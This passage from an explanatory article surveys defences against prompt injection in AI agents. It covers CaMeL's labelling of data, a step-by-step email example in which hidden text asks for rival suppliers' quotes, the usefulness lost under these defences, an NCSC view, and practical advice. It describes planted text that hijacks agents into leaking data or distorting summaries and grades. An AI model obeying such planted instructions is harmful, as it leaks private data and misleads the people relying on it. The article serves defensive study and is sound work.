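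CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM design with a program and attaches labels to every value. The labels record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each action, ordinary software checks the labels against a written policy and allows or refuses the action. This check doesn't involve a model that planted text could manipulate.

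In information-flow control, software attaches labels to data that restrict how it can be used. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of label. Integrity labels stop untrustworthy data from influencing sensitive actions, and confidentiality labels stop private data from reaching people who aren't allowed to see it. When the software combines several values, the result keeps the strictest of their labels.

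Microsoft illustrates this with an employee called Alex, who asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not entitled to see the figures, has written too. Alex and Priya may read her email, and Alex and Marco may read his. A reply based on both emails may go only to people on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

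Marco is not in the result, so the agent can't send him the reply without asking Alex. The check that stops theft also stops ordinary mistakes like this one, where nobody planted an instruction.

### One email request, step by step

Suppose a buyer tells an assistant built this way: "Lena at Northgate has emailed about one of our orders. Reply with its delivery date." Lena's email contains a request in hidden text for the prices other suppliers have quoted.

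| Step | What carries it out | May it see untrusted text? | May it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a plan from the buyer's request | Planning model | No | It chooses the actions but doesn't perform them |
| Fetch Lena's email and label it untrusted | Ordinary software | It copies the text without interpreting it | It may only fetch |
| Find the order number in the email | Reading model | Yes | No |
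| Look up the delivery date | Ordinary software | It handles the order number as a labelled value | It may read the order records |
| Check the recipient and the date against the policy | Ordinary software | It checks labels, not wording | It may allow or refuse |
| Send the reply to Lena's address in the company's address book | Ordinary software | It inserts the date into the reply | Yes, if the check succeeds |

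The hidden text can fool the reading model, but that model can't search for the quotations or send anything. The planning model could request both actions, but it never reads the email or the reading model's answer. It uses a placeholder for the order number, and the software fills in the value later.

The reading model could still return the wrong order number. If the order belongs to a rival supplier, the policy blocks the email because Northgate isn't permitted to see that order's date. If it is another Northgate order, the check passes and Lena gets the wrong date. The company could forbid any untrusted text from affecting an outgoing email, but then the assistant could never answer an outsider's question. A practical policy therefore controls who receives an email more strictly than what the email contains.

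The design also requires a request from which the planning model can work out the steps in advance. If the buyer had written "do whatever Lena asks", the model could not have made a plan without reading the email.

### The price of stronger guarantees

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected such designs to limit an email assistant only slightly, because the choice of actions rarely depends on what an email says. However, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completes half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its policy checks are switched on. The loss was far greater in the task-tampering benchmark, where agents using CaMeL completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks.

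Much of the loss occurs because untrusted labels spread. Once an agent has read one untrusted email, the software may label everything the agent writes afterwards as untrusted and block the rest of the job. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive functions to separate agents reduces the loss. The analysis modelled how labels spread without running any language models, so it doesn't show how real agents would behave.

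Later systems are designed to recover some of the lost usefulness. When a rule blocks an action, *APPA* (2026) looks for a permitted way to continue. In controlled tests, it completed 64 to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If the runs were independent, the true attack success rate could still be about 0.2%. The paper has a company-affiliated author, and the result depends on the policies chosen for the tests.

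Garby and colleagues built an agent that completed about as many banking tasks with its checks on as CaMeL did with its checks off. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They also used a computer to verify a proof that the software tracks labels correctly. CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found ways for information to escape its tracking, which matters because a guarantee covers only the parts of a system that the tracking reaches.

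Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole plan against rules before any step runs. A rule might forbid sending messages to an address taken from untrusted text, or require someone to approve an action before it happens. Checking early avoids wasted work and lets the planner repair its plan, but the method sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Agents that work together need extra protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that one CaMeL agent can pass planted text to another in a message, and that the second agent's planning model then treats it as a trusted request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a remedy called multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

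A flow-control defence need not cost much to run, but it can slow the tool down. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) reports a small test on live Gmail and Notion accounts in which one such defence, FlowSeal, averaged 24.3 model calls per run, compared with 10.3 for a defence that relied on a model's judgement. The extra calls cost only about $0.0005 per run, but at the average interval between calls, a run would take roughly 100 seconds instead of 63.

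Costa and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft designed a planner called FIDES that enforces these labels. Microsoft has released it in Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026), and has added similar support to GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming assistant. It describes both as experimental. In Agent Framework, developers have to label each source of data, and the software treats unlabelled sources as trusted and public, so forgetting to label a mailbox could undo the protection.

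### Can prompt injection be solved?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. He argues that a language model only predicts the next token, so markers, training and warnings can make an attack less likely to succeed but can't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. He concludes that a company should not use a language model where it can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns of a wave of breaches like those that preceded better defences against SQL injection.

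Developers have more reason to emphasise progress, and attack success rates have fallen with each new generation of models. Their best argument for improving the model itself is that doing so protects a general-purpose assistant without restricting what the user can ask. But Google describes defending its own office programs as continuous work, and Microsoft writes that "security can't depend solely on probabilistic mitigations". Microsoft advises designers to assume that an attacker can make an agent do anything it can do for its user.

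Beurer-Kellner and colleagues seek guarantees from system design rather than waiting for a language model that nobody can fool. They note that image-recognition models remain easy to fool after more than a decade of research. Their strongest argument is that the system around a model can be secure even if the model is not. For example, planted text can't make a model send email if the model has no means of sending it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise recommends using information-flow control as well as narrow permissions, but acknowledges that deciding which parts of a model's context to label separately is still an open problem.

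These positions conflict less than they seem to. David C is sceptical about the model, and he recommends the design research, including CaMeL, as a way to limit harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. The remaining dispute is over how much usefulness a company must give up to get such guarantees. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects this loss to shrink as models get better at planning, and Garby and colleagues' results support that expectation for a narrow set of banking tasks. For a general office assistant, the evidence so far favours David C's position.

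A guarantee can also be correct but not cover what the user cares about. For example, a system can prove that a stranger did not choose an email's recipient without proving that anything in the email is true.

### Protecting a summary, a contract review or a grade

Defences against leaks control where data goes and which actions a tool takes. They don't stop a distorted summary, because it goes to the right person through the right channel. Microsoft advises developers that they don't need FIDES, one of these defences, if "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". That advice is sensible, but graders and contract reviewers still need some other protection against wrong answers.

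Separating the reading model from the planning model doesn't help much either, because the reading model writes the summary or chooses the mark. The map-reduce design gives some protection. If a separate model reads each of three quotations, text in one can't change how the tool describes the other two, but it can still make the tool exaggerate the merits of the quotation that contains it.

The most direct defence is to make the tool's answers easy to check against their source. A contract tool can quote the clause that limits liability instead of only rating its risk, and ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words appear on the visible page. For a price or a refund, the software can take the figure from an agreed record and show where it came from. These checks catch false statements better than omissions, because a clause the tool leaves out has no quotation to check. A fixed list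 of questions helps catch omissions. If the question about termination is unanswered, for example, the lawyer knows to look in the contract.

A tool could answer once from a document's extracted text and once from images of its pages, then alert the user if the answers conflict. This might expose hidden text because the two readings use different inputs, but it would roughly double the processing. If two models read the same text, their agreement is weak evidence that a claim is true, because the same false claim may mislead both.

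Human review protects better when the reviewer decides independently than when they approve a suggested answer. Checking every answer may remove the reason for using the tool, and checking a sample can miss many of the manipulated ones. Suppose planted text has raised five students' marks in a class of 200. A teacher who re-marks 20 randomly chosen essays, at ten minutes each, needs more than three hours and has only about a 41% chance of including any of the five. Re-marking a sample can show that the grader is unreliable, but it doesn't correct marks outside the sample. If one mark decides whether a student passes, a person should read that student's essay before seeing the tool's mark.

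### What buyers, administrators and users can do

A buyer can ask the seller what the tool reads, what it can access and which actions it takes without approval. David C advises caution about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and prefers sellers who can explain how their product reduces it. The seller should report how often repeated, adaptive attacks succeed against the finished product, and what share of ordinary tasks it completes with the same defences switched on. A buyer can also test a contract or grading tool with two files that look identical, one containing a harmless hidden sentence, and see whether the answers differ. The purchase contract can require the seller to keep logs and report any breach.

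An administrator can start by listing the tools that read text from outsiders, then remove any access or outgoing channel those tools don't need. Old sharing links and forgotten groups should be among the first things checked. The administrator should also separate tools that read public forms from those that send email, and check that the company or its supplier still owns every approved domain. Logs should record what the model read and which actions it attempted. David C points out that attackers often need several tries, so failed actions can be an early warning. The administrator should review permissions again after any update that adds new abilities.

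When the task allows it, a user can give an assistant one chosen file instead of a whole mailbox. Before acting on a summary, the user should open the original and check the amount, date, name or clause the decision depends on. Users should be as suspicious of security alerts and links in a summary as of those in an email, and it is safer to visit the service directly. When the assistant asks for approval, the user should check the recipient, read the full message, and refuse any action unrelated to the original request. If a tool suddenly recommends one supplier or excuses a weak essay, the user should read the source before asking the tool to explain its answer, because the explanation may be based on the same planted text.
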